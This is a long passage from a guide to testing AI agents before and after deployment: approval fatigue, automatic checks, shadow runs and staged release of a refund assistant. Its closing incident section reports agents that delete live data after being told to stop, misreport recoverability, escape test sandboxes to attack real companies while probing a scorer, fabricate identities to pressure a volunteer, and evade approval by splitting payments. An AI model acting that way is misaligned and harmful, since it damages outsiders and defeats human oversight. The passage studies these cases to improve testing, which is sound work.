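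Realistic error rates cost more to test. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, clerks must make 4,000 decisions to encounter 200 planted errors. At two minutes each and $20 an hour, that comes to about $2,700 in clerks' time for the group that sees recommendations. If 1% are wrong, it takes 20,000 decisions and about $13,300. The retailer could begin with the cheaper test, with a higher error rate, but it should treat the result as optimistic.

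The planted errors should resemble those the assistant made in the sandbox. Suppose clerks catch 90% of wrong amounts, which they can compare with the price on the screen, but only 10% of misread policy clauses. A test with equal numbers of each would give a catch rate of 50%. If four in five of the assistant's real errors are misread clauses, clerks will catch only 26% of its errors. Testers should report the rate for each kind of error, and include errors that clerks can't see, such as overlooking a refund in progress that the order record doesn't show.

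Clerks should know they are taking part in a test, but not that it measures how they respond to bad advice. Testers should explain the purpose afterwards. Managers shouldn't use the results to discipline individuals, because clerks may then overturn more advice in the next test just to look careful.

#### Comparing screens

The same experiment can compare two ways of presenting the same advice. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes a randomised experiment in which radiologists reviewed patient cases with different kinds of explanation from a language model. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy the most. A differential diagnosis, which lists the possible conditions, made them more likely to follow incorrect advice. The same formats may not suit the retailer's refunds, but changing the screen may change *d* even if the model stays the same.

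Researchers are also testing warnings. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, randomised 72 AI-trained doctors, who each evaluated six cases with advice from a newer version of ChatGPT. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the nudge combines information about the model's general accuracy with a colour showing its confidence in each case. The trial tests both parts together, so it can't show which one matters. As with any confidence score, a colour that is green for nearly every recommendation doesn't help clerks decide which ones to check, and it might make them less careful.

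### How often people approve an agent's requests

An approval-gated agent asks for a yes or no, often many times a day. The best data on how people respond come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97%.

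A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless. Suppose 3% of an agent's requests are wrong. A perfect reviewer would reject exactly those and approve 97%. A reviewer who rejected 3% of requests at random, without reading them, would also approve 97% but catch only 3% of the errors. The retailer can tell the two reviewers apart only by planting requests that it knows to be wrong.

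Anthropic tested whether people reviewing permission prompts would reject a clearly dangerous command. The participants were 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed the dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers rejected the command 143 times (13.6%). The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

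At that rate, the approval step gives little protection. If 1% of an agent's requests were wrong and reviewers caught 13.6% of those, 0.86% of all requests would still be wrong and approved.

The figure may not apply to people protecting their own work, because the testers had no project to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. On the other hand, people often take more care when they know someone is watching. The decline over a session is consistent with fatigue, but if testers who click quickly are also more likely to reach 50 prompts, the later figure partly reflects a different mix of testers. Anthropic published the study to explain why it was replacing most permission prompts with an automatic check, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

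That check, in which a model decides whether to block each action, stopped 89% of the same commands. It missed 116, and the testers had caught only six of those. Having the testers review the commands that the automatic check let through would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. When two checks miss the same errors, combining them adds much less protection than their separate scores suggest. An automatic check also needs its own testing. In an international report on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that people may struggle to understand and verify oversight in which AI supervises AI.

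Anthropic also compared sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded them for serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, and found it in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users had chosen their own settings, so differences in their tasks may explain part of the gap.

People who tire of approval requests may also switch them off. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether. The retailer should find out whether clerks can do something similar, such as ticking "don't ask again" or approving a whole page of refunds at once.

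Users who give fewer approvals may still be supervising the agent. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users who had completed 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users may be watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. This can work for programming, where users can often undo a change, but a clerk who interrupts Version B after it has sent the money is too late.

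### When reviewers do catch errors

Human approval may still be worth having despite these results. On this view, people review badly when a system asks them too often and shows them too little, but they catch errors when requests are few, clear and easy to check.

The behavior of Claude Code users gives some support to this view. They reject only 3% of individual permission requests, but 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Plans come up less often than permission requests, and they describe what the agent intends to do in terms that users can compare with what they wanted. However, users may reject a plan because they changed their minds or prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors they catch.

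In the trial in Pakistan, doctors had an average of 12.5 minutes for each case and could see the patient's details and consult other sources. On the rough estimate above, they still chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with faulty advice. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands while working on another task. The two studies differ in too many ways to show that time and evidence account for the gap, but having more of each would plausibly help reviewers.

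Reducing the number of requests won't be enough by itself, because even early in a session, Anthropic's testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands. They may not have read the commands, or may not have understood them. Reviewers need time, a reason to read each request, and a way to check what it would do.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, and says that its automatic check does not replace careful human review of those changes. This advice is more credible because it runs against Anthropic's commercial interest in the automatic check.

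### Designing and testing the approval step

The retailer should ask clerks to approve only the refunds where their judgement matters, and use software limits for the rest. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval for actions where an error would do serious harm, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 monthly refunds are above $200. If clerks have 83 hours a month for approvals, they can spend ten minutes on each of those 500, or 30 seconds on each of the 10,000.

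The approval screen should let the clerk check the refund without relying on the assistant's account of it. It should show the original price, every refund paid or in progress, the customer's message and the relevant policy clause. The amount and recipient should come directly from the payment command, because a summary written by the assistant may describe a $900 payment as $300. Testers should create this mismatch and confirm that the clerk sees $900.

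For large batches, clerks could approve a plan instead of individual payments. After a product recall, a clerk might approve refunds of $45 each for 400 named orders, a total of $18,000. The payment system would then reject any refund for more than $45 or for an order not on the list. The clerk would make one decision large enough to justify several minutes of attention, instead of 400 small ones. A mistake in the plan could affect every customer on the list, so testers should plant errors in plans too, such as 20 orders for a product that wasn't recalled.

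Before launch, the retailer can compare two designs by randomly assigning clerks to see either the full evidence or a short message with an "approve" button, and planting the same wrong refunds in both groups. A third group could enter the amount they think is right before seeing the assistant's figure. This would take longer, but clerks couldn't copy a number they hadn't seen.

The acceptance threshold should apply to the clerks and the screen together. If clerks catch all of 30 planted errors, the retailer can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 10% of errors like those, provided the 30 results are independent. Results from one clerk checking 30 requests in an afternoon aren't independent, so the test should include everyone who will approve refunds, on different days and at different points in their shifts. The threshold should also limit how many correct refunds clerks reject,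 because a clerk who rejected everything would catch every error.

Testers should also check whether the agent can avoid the approval step. The Directorate and its partners recommend regularly assessing whether an agent can bypass safeguards, including human review. Version B could avoid approval without hostile intent by splitting a $350 refund into two payments of $175, perhaps because an earlier attempt to pay the full amount had failed. The payment system should add up all refunds on an order and require approval once the total exceeds $200.

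Clerks may become less vigilant after launch as they get used to an assistant that is usually right. The retailer can keep planting a few wrong requests each month, in a form that the payment system will never execute, and compare the catch rate with the rate before launch. If clerks caught 85% before launch and catch 40% six months later, the approval step no longer provides the protection that justified the assistant's authority. The retailer should then stop the assistant from preparing large refunds until clerks have passed the test again with a changed screen or workload.

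## Trial runs on live work

A sandbox contains only the requests and faults that testers thought of. To find others, the retailer has to try the assistant on real requests, which it can do gradually. In shadow running, the assistant works on live cases while the retailer records its outputs without using them. In a staged release, the retailer gives it real cases or permissions in steps, and decides on each step based on the results so far. The first step is often a canary release, in which the assistant handles a small share of requests, perhaps one in a hundred.

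*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to software that learns control by trial and error, describes a typical order for testing. The team first tests the software on stored data and in simulators, then runs it in shadow mode beside the existing controller, then gives it a limited release. The team releases it fully only after testing its monitoring and its procedure for returning to the old system.

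### Shadow running

Before shadow running starts, the assistant should have passed its sandbox tests, and the retailer should have a system for recording trajectories. Huo and colleagues recommend keeping the trajectories for at least as long as the rollout lasts. Even Version B needs a read-only login at this stage. Its payment tool only records the proposed refund, and testers should confirm this with permission tests before connecting it to live orders.

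Each request then goes to a clerk as usual, and a copy goes to the assistant at the same time. If the copy arrives an hour later, the order record may already show the clerk's refund, and the assistant can match the clerk's decision just by reading the record. The clerk never sees the assistant's answer.

When the assistant and the clerk disagree, either one may be wrong. Suppose they disagree on 150 of 3,000 requests. Experienced staff review all 150 without knowing which answer came from whom, and find that the assistant was wrong in 30 and the clerk in 120. The assistant's error rate is then at least 1% and the clerks' at least 4%. Both rates could be higher, because the assistant and the clerk can make the same mistake. For example, an order record that leaves out refunds in progress would mislead both, so staff should also review a random sample of the cases where they agreed.

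Hospitals use the same method and call it a silent trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines silent evaluation as testing a model in the setting where it will be used without affecting patients or the running of the hospital. In one example from Britain's National Health Service, an AI system looked for abnormalities in chest X-rays to help prioritise possible lung cancers. According to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, radiologists and other clinicians could not see the system's outputs during the evaluation. The researchers reviewed the outputs afterwards and used the findings to choose settings and prepare a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use.

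The researchers point out that this design removed any risk of automation bias. It also prevented them from measuring that bias, since nobody had any advice to follow. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests that shadow running can show a system's effect on workflow as well as its accuracy, but outputs that nobody uses probably can't show much about how people would work with them. For Version A, the retailer needs a second stage in which it shows the advice to a few clerks and measures their final decisions.

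Shadow running does show how the assistant handles the real mix of cases. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* gives this as the main reason for the silent stage, and describes checks for bias across patient groups as a core requirement of ethics boards. The retailer can likewise compare error rates between customers who write fluent English and those who write broken English.

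Silent trials have no standard form. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals oversee AI after development, cites Tikhomirov and colleagues' finding that terms and reporting vary widely and no formal guidance exists. An international project is now writing some. Its leader, McCradden, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* that she would like silent trials to become mandatory. Until there is a standard, a buyer whose supplier claims to have run a silent trial should ask how many cases it covered and who judged the answers.

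### Open and closed loops

Researchers in automated driving distinguish open-loop from closed-loop tests. In an open-loop test, the software receives a recorded drive and plans the steering at each moment, and testers compare its plan with what the human driver did. The software's plan doesn't change the recording. In a closed-loop test, usually in a simulator, the software steers, and its steering determines its next input.

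The two tests can give very different results. A program that always repeats the driver's last steering movement would score well on a recorded motorway drive, because drivers rarely turn the wheel sharply and the recording puts the car back in its lane at every step. It would leave the road at the first bend if it had to steer by itself. A better program could fail more gradually. It might steer slightly too far left, end up in a position that no careful driver had recorded, and make a larger mistake there.

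Shadow running is an open-loop test on live data. The open loop matters little for Version A, because its lookups change nothing and its work on a case ends when it gives its advice. Version B keeps working after it proposes a payment, so the shadow system has to return some result for a payment that never happened. The three obvious ways to do this all have drawbacks.

- The run can end at the proposed payment, which leaves every later step untested.
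- The payment tool can return a false confirmation. The order record will still show no refund, so the assistant has to continue with contradictory information.
- The tool can return the result of the clerk's payment. The assistant then continues from the clerk's action, even if it had proposed something else.

The conversation has the same problem. If Version B would have asked for a photograph of the broken lamp but the clerk didn't ask for one, no photograph arrives.

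If one request in 100 has a slow payment confirmation, as before, about 30 of the 3,000 shadow requests would have one, but the clerk, rather than Version B, would be waiting for it. The retailer could therefore complete the shadow run without an error and still have no evidence about whether Version B pays twice.

In medicine, a good prediction also may not lead to a good result. *AI as an intervention* argues that hospitals should judge AI by whether patients do better. It gives silent trials a limited role, since they can measure an early outcome correlated with the one that matters, but the final evidence has to come from a trial in which the AI affects care.

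### Releasing the agent to a small share of cases

After shadow running, the retailer might let Version B handle 1% of requests for a month, which is about 100 cases. The chance of missing a rare fault in so few cases is high. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 requests, the chance that it doesn't appear in 100 is

0.999^100 = 0.90, or 90%

If a fault affects one payment in 1,000, the chance that it never occurs in a trial of 3,000 payments is 0.999^3,000, or 5%. If it does occur, someone still has to recognise it. If staff check only one payment in five, they see 600 of the 3,000, and the chance of missing the fault rises to 55%.

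The first 100 cases are still useful because they can reveal common faults and problems with the live connections, such as a bank that formats its confirmations differently from the mock payment tool. A cap of 100 payments of up to $200 each also limits the retailer's refund losses to $20,000. The payment system should count payments instead of cases, because an assistant that paid every $200 refund twice could spend $40,000 on 100 cases. The cap doesn't limit other harm, such as an email that reveals a customer's address.

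*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that look after computer services, recommends starting with an action that is frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. Its example is Narya, a system that prevents failures in cloud computing. Narya's designers limited it to a fixed set of repairs and ran nine experiments on live systems. Giving store credit for small refunds would be a similar starting point for Version B.

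A full plan for Version B might look like this.

| Stage | Requests | Limit on payments | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Copies of 3,000 requests | No payments | At most five wrong proposals |
| First payments | 1% for a month, about 100 | 100 payments of up to $200, or $20,000 in total | Every payment matches the bank's records, and staff have stopped the live system and restored it |
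| Wider release | 10% for three months, about 3,000 | $3,000 a day | At most five wrong refunds and no duplicates |
| Full release | All small refunds | $30,000 a day | Regular checks continue |

With five errors in 3,000 cases, the retailer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below the 0.4% it can tolerate. The first 100 payments are too few to establish this, because even with no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be 3% under the 3/*n* rule.

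The retailer should choose the cases at random, because if managers give the assistant only easy requests, the results will apply only to easy requests. It is also better to randomize by customer than by message. For example, a customer who writes twice can get a double refund. If the retailer assigns 10% of messages at random, both messages go to the assistant only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so the fault is 100 times rarer than it will be after full release. If it assigns 10% of customers, both messages go to the assistant 10% of the time. A small share still won't show what happens when thousands of runs compete for the same payment system, so the retailer also needs to run a load test in the sandbox.

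### Stopping and going back

A team should write down the conditions for each stage before looking at its results. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a team that did this for a program that watches a live agent for errors. In shadow mode, the program only recorded its verdicts; once fully switched on, its verdicts would lower quality scores and alert a person. Before reading the shadow data, the team decided to switch the program on if there was no recurring pattern of false alarms left to fix, if it had found at least one real error or raised no alarms at all, and if it was cheap to run. The team had previously trusted a "verified" safeguard that did nothing, and had left useful ones in shadow mode out of caution.

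These conditions are lenient, since a program that has found nothing can still pass. The team argues that this is acceptable because a single setting returns the program to shadow mode. A retailer needs stricter conditions for Version B, because changing a setting would stop further payments without recovering those already made.

Too much caution can also leave an assistant in trials indefinitely. Towers (2026), who heads a data science unit at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), writes in *AI Live Testing* that the FCA wants to help firms move beyond "perpetual pilots". Each stage should therefore have an end date by which the retailer moves the assistant to the next stage, repairs it or abandons it.

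Some failures, such as a payment above $200 without approval or a payment made after a stop command, should end a stage the first time they happen because they mean a software limit has failed. For refunds of the wrong amount, the retailer can set the number of errors that ends the stage. If it stops the wider release at the sixth wrong refund, an assistant that gets 1% of refunds wrong will reach that point after about 600 requests on average, or in less than three weeks. The rule also stops some good assistants. One with a true error rate of 0.1% would reach six errors within 3,000 requests about 8% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.2% would do so more than half the time. The retailer should therefore pause at the sixth error and investigate before deciding whether the assistant is unfit.

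The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. At full release, if the restriction had to wait for a person to decide, a fault that started on Friday morning could cost $90,000 by Monday, even with the daily ceiling in place.

The triggers should include a loss of information as well as errors. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* recommends returning an agent to shadow mode if it starts taking more actions that its evidence doesn't support, or if the monitoring coverage changes. The agent should stay there until it has passed tests on recorded cases and another limited release. If the payment system stopped sending its ledger to the monitoring team, for example, nobody could tell whether Version B was working correctly.

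Going back to recommendations also requires people to do the work. Just checking 10,000 recommendations a month, at two minutes each, takes 333 hours. If the retailer has moved its clerks to other jobs, it can't withdraw the assistant's authority to act without making customers wait.

A change to the system can also send it back a stage. If the supplier replaces the model halfway through the wider release, the retailer has evidence from 1,500 cases for each of two models instead of 3,000 for one. The retailer should keep the same version throughout the trial if the supplier allows this, and otherwise restart the count if the model changes.

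### Promoting a recommender

Many companies will use an agent that recommends before they use one that acts. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 80% of the 105 financial firms that answered a Bank of England and FCA survey in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. A firm that has a year of good results from such an agent will be tempted to treat them as evidence that the agent can act alone.

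The main danger is using the wrong error rate. In the earlier example, clerks' corrections cut Version A's rate of wrong refunds from 1% to 0.4%, the highest rate the retailer can accept. If the retailer lets the assistant issue refunds without a clerk's review because of the 0.4% rate, the rate will go back up to 1%. The retailer needs to measure how often the assistant's recommendations were wrong before clerks corrected them. It should also check what the clerks did before consulting the assistant. If they usually asked customers for missing order numbers first, Version A has had little practice with incomplete requests.

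| Evidence about Version A | Use in deciding about Version B |
|---|---|
| Past requests with agreed answers | Reuse them as test cases |
| Permission tests on reading orders | They still apply if the login and its settings are the same |
| Accuracy of its advice | Use it to choose which refunds to start with, then measure again with the new tools and instructions |
| Share of errors that clerks catch | Measure again for large refunds, because clerks will have a different screen and task |
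| Resistance to slanted advice | Keep the attacks, and add others that aim for a payment |
| Final error rate after review | It doesn't apply to small refunds, which no clerk will review |

Version A's record doesn't cover duplicate payments, recovery from a half-finished job, stopping, spending limits or confirmation emails, so all of these need new tests.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* holds that promotion should depend on the authority an agent has already exercised, not on how capable its model is. It recommends that, before raising that authority, reviewers ask which records and dates support the agent's claims, which tools it can call and which of those change something. They should also ask how the agent expresses uncertainty or declines to act, what confirms a recovery, what triggers a rollback, and which level of testing supports the authority requested. On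 the last question, Version B's 3,000 good shadow cases support letting the assistant prepare refunds for approval, but they don't include any payments.

In a stage where clerks must approve each refund, the approved refunds are really paid, so the assistant has to deal with some real consequences of its actions, such as slow confirmations and customers' replies. But good clerks stop most of the wrong payments, so the assistant rarely has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. Testers still have to create those situations in the sandbox.

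### Live trials under a regulator

The FCA runs a programme called AI Live Testing, in which financial firms try AI on real customers with advice from the regulator and Advai, a testing company. *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* requires each firm to have a working system that has already gone through some tests, list the system's risks, and show how it would test the system live against those risks. The FCA and the firm first discuss the system and its risks, then examine the firm's plan for testing and monitoring. The firm begins live testing only after these steps, and then evaluates the findings with the FCA. Each group of firms takes part for about six months. The FCA can suspend a firm at any time, and a firm that materially changes what its AI is for may lose its place.

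The first group included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The FCA (2026) then chose eight more firms, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, which began testing in April 2026. Their projects include credit score insights, checks for money laundering and payments by agents. The regulator had planned to publish an evaluation in late 2026 but now expects it in the first quarter of 2027. Until then, a firm's participation shows that it met the entry conditions, not that its system performed well. Under its terms, the programme doesn't cover auditing, certification or compliance with other frameworks.

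In *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026), one participant, GoCardless, describes an agent that discusses a donation with a customer and sets up a Direct Debit, a standing permission to collect money from a bank account. The customer confirms the payment on a GoCardless form inside the chat. The company went live in September 2026 with Trussell, a charity that supports food banks, and later added one-off payments.

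This agent is approval-gated, and the payer is the approver. Approval should work better here than it does for a clerk with hundreds of refunds to review, because the payer wants the amount to be right, reviews a single payment and can cancel the Direct Debit later. GoCardless began with a regular payment that customers can cancel, which fits the advice to start with reversible actions. The company says the trial confirmed its idea that bank payments suit agents better than cards, but it sells bank payments, and its write-up doesn't give the number of payments or errors or compare them with card payments.

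### Whether a live trial is just deployment

The objection that a live trial is really deployment is correct for any stage in which the assistant affects real people. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund loses the same money whether the retailer calls it a trial or a launch. The FCA itself describes its programme as "deployment of AI systems in controlled live market environments". Calling it a trial can be justified if the retailer limits the number of cases and the money at stake, checks every result, and has committed in advance to stopping. A "pilot" that handles every request and has no end date has none of these protections.

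Shadow running is different because it doesn't affect any decision. It still carries some risk, since it copies real messages and orders into a new system, possibly one that another company runs. Silent studies still go through ethics review, although the orthopaedic guide notes that they usually qualify for a faster one.

Asking for consent answers part of the objection, because a customer who agrees to deal with the assistant, and can switch to a clerk at any time without waiting longer, has accepted some of the risk. The EU's AI Act includes consent in its rules for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions. But people who agree to use an AI assistant may be more patient than other customers or write more clearly, so the assistant may do worse than it did in the trial when everyone has to use it.

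Notifying customers requires less of them than seeking their consent, but it also protects them less. It can help the retailer find errors that its records don't show, such as a refusal that looks reasonable in the log but was based on a misread photograph. For this to work, customers need to know that software made the decision and how to reach a person. They may also need to know who will correct a mistake. In a YouGov survey of 2,184 UK adults for GoCardless (2026), 32% said they would not know who was responsible if an AI assistant's payment went wrong, and 30% said they would not know whether they would get their money back.

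Making actions reversible offers the most protection, because the retailer can then undo harm even to people who never read the notice. The retailer can also arrange to bear the cost of most mistakes during the trial. Version B could approve small refunds but send a clerk every request it would refuse, and customers could keep any overpayment. A wrong payment would cost the retailer up to $200, and the assistant could not deny a customer a refund on its own. The trial would provide no evidence about letting the assistant refuse refunds by itself, so clerks should keep making those decisions after launch.

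## Incidents in deployment and during testing

Failures at other organisations can suggest tests that a team hasn't thought of. For each failure, testers need to know what authority the system had, what went wrong and which test would have exposed the problem. They also need to know who gave the account, because many accounts come from only one side.

### Agents that damaged live systems

Automated systems caused large losses before they contained language models. In 2012, the American firm Knight Capital used software that placed share orders without a person approving each one. Staff installed a new version on all but one of the firm's servers. Old code on the remaining server then sent a flood of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the system had emailed staff about an error before trading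 opened, but nobody acted. Staff then made the losses worse by removing the new version from the servers where it worked.

Comparing the software on every server would have exposed the fault, and rehearsing the return to the old version might have revealed the danger of doing so. A limit on total orders, like Version B's daily ceiling, would have capped the loss. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings, but the main facts are largely undisputed.

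In July 2025, a programming agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying it out. He had told the agent to make no more changes. The agent told him that the data could not be restored, but he was able to restore it. It also wrote that it had panicked, but a model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with the real cause. The agent's permissions covered the live database, so only an instruction protected it. A permission test would have shown this if testers had used the agent's login to send a delete command to a copy of the database with the same settings. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to separate test databases from live ones and to add a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss, which would make it a recommender.

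In September 2026, an instruction to leave live data alone again failed to protect it. A developer asked Anthropic's Claude Code to repair some software by working on copies of the files. Ten of the 11 jobs went well, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. The last involved rebuilding a test copy that contained 614 links to folders of live files. The agent's clean-up followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files.

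Testers could have exposed this fault by putting a similar link in a sandbox, pointing it at a folder the agent should leave alone, and checking both the test copy and that folder after the run. Checking only the end state of the test copy would have missed the damage. The account depends on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, and most commenters blamed the developer. In TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the developer admits that he was not using version control properly, so he had no separate copy from which to restore what the agent deleted.

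In other incidents, the damage also depended on whether the data could be recovered. William Baude, a law professor in Chicago, asked Claude to update some page numbers, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered them from an online backup, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July 2026 an agent mistook a live database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data. A company that classes an action as reversible because it has backups should therefore check them by deleting a test database and trying to restore it.

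A successful small-scale trial can give false confidence. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, tried an assistant called OpenClaw on a test email account, where it worked correctly, and then connected it to her main account. According to 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails and continued after she told it to stop. The retailer can test for this kind of failure by filling the sandbox with as many orders as the live system holds and sending the stop command while the assistant is processing them.

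Press accounts can be unreliable even about who made the agent. In April 2026, an agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds. Tom's Hardware describes it as a Claude agent that deleted a storage volume to get past an obstacle. The summary of *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) blames Cursor, a programming tool, and wrongly says Anthropic operates it. Such errors matter to a buyer because different companies may be responsible for the model, the harness and the storage permissions, and each can fix only its own part.

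### Advice that people relied on

Hundreds of American hospitals used an alert from the software company Epic to identify patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alert could only warn staff, who decided what to do. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the alert on their own hospital's patients. The alert missed about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it went off for almost a fifth of all patients. A silent trial at the hospital would have revealed this before any doctor saw an alert.

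Epic objected that the researchers had not accounted for the tuning hospitals need to do before using the alert. If Epic is right, this is another reason for local testing, since a hospital can't choose good settings without trying them on its own patients. The study measured how well the alert worked, so it doesn't show how many patients were harmed.

In a more recent case, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. He did so, but the airline refused the refund because its policy didn't allow later claims. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him. Air Canada argued that he could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why he should have known which page to trust.

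The chatbot couldn't make payments, but its advice still cost the airline money. Testers could have found the error by comparing its answers with the current policy. No employee read the advice first, so the only person who could have caught the error was a customer who didn't know the rules. If the retailer shows Version A's recommendations to customers as well as clerks, it can't assume that customers will catch as many errors as clerks do.

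### Tests that harmed outsiders

In 2026, several organisations discovered that their tests of AI agents had affected real companies and people, which sandboxes are meant to prevent. The most serious cases came from cyber-security tests, in which agents try to break into computer systems so that developers can measure how dangerous the models might be.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit weaknesses in software. The agents could install software through an internal service, which they also used to leave messages for one another and, by exploiting previously unknown flaws, to reach the internet. Between July 11 and 13, they took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and obtained limited private data,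 according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with help from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI names attempts to look up solutions online as a main driver of the attack, while METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already worked out the answers, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

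METR's report also has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 long transcripts, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information, but METR states that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The investigators did not examine how OpenAI had responded, so the account of the warnings OpenAI missed comes from the company.

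OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models had broken into the live systems of three organisations. The models had permission to attack what should have been a closed, fictional network. They were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. One fictional company shared its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real company. In another test, a model published a harmful software package on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Testers would have found the open connection by trying to load an ordinary website from inside the sandbox.

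Anthropic considers these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend). Its evidence only partly supports that view. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recorded in its reasoning that the target was real but continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real, then dismissed the possibility. An unreleased research model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison of the models.

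The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cyber-security challenge 122 times with seven models, and deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions in total against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the worst case, an agent created false identities to pressure a volunteer to accept harmful code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. It remains unclear how far the agents, in their reasoning, treated these people as part of a fictional exercise.

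Less specialised tests have also affected outsiders. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In another test, a research model submitted a real government form after it lost access to the practice copy. Anthropic considers the impact of these cases minimal, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. The police treated the tip as spam but said it was unacceptable that Anthropic took two months to find and report it.

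### Causes and delays

Tasks with no legitimate solution contributed to the failures at OpenAI and AISI. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly implied that an agent could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. However, some of AISI's agents also went beyond the task when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly, so impossible tasks do not fully explain the failures.

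The developers had also switched off many of their products' safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and harness from OpenAI's products. This preliminary result is further evidence that tests of a model alone may not predict how a whole agent will behave.

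Most of these incidents went unnoticed for days or months.

| Incident | First known harm or attempt | When testers found it | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems |
| Anthropic's first three cases | April | July 24 | A review after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | Collecting transcripts for METR |
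| False police tip | July 18 | September 28 | A wider review of Anthropic's tests |
| AISI's 19 actions | July 25 | July 28 | An alert about unusual outgoing data |

Anthropic missed the fourth case in its first search because it overlooked a set of transcripts. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

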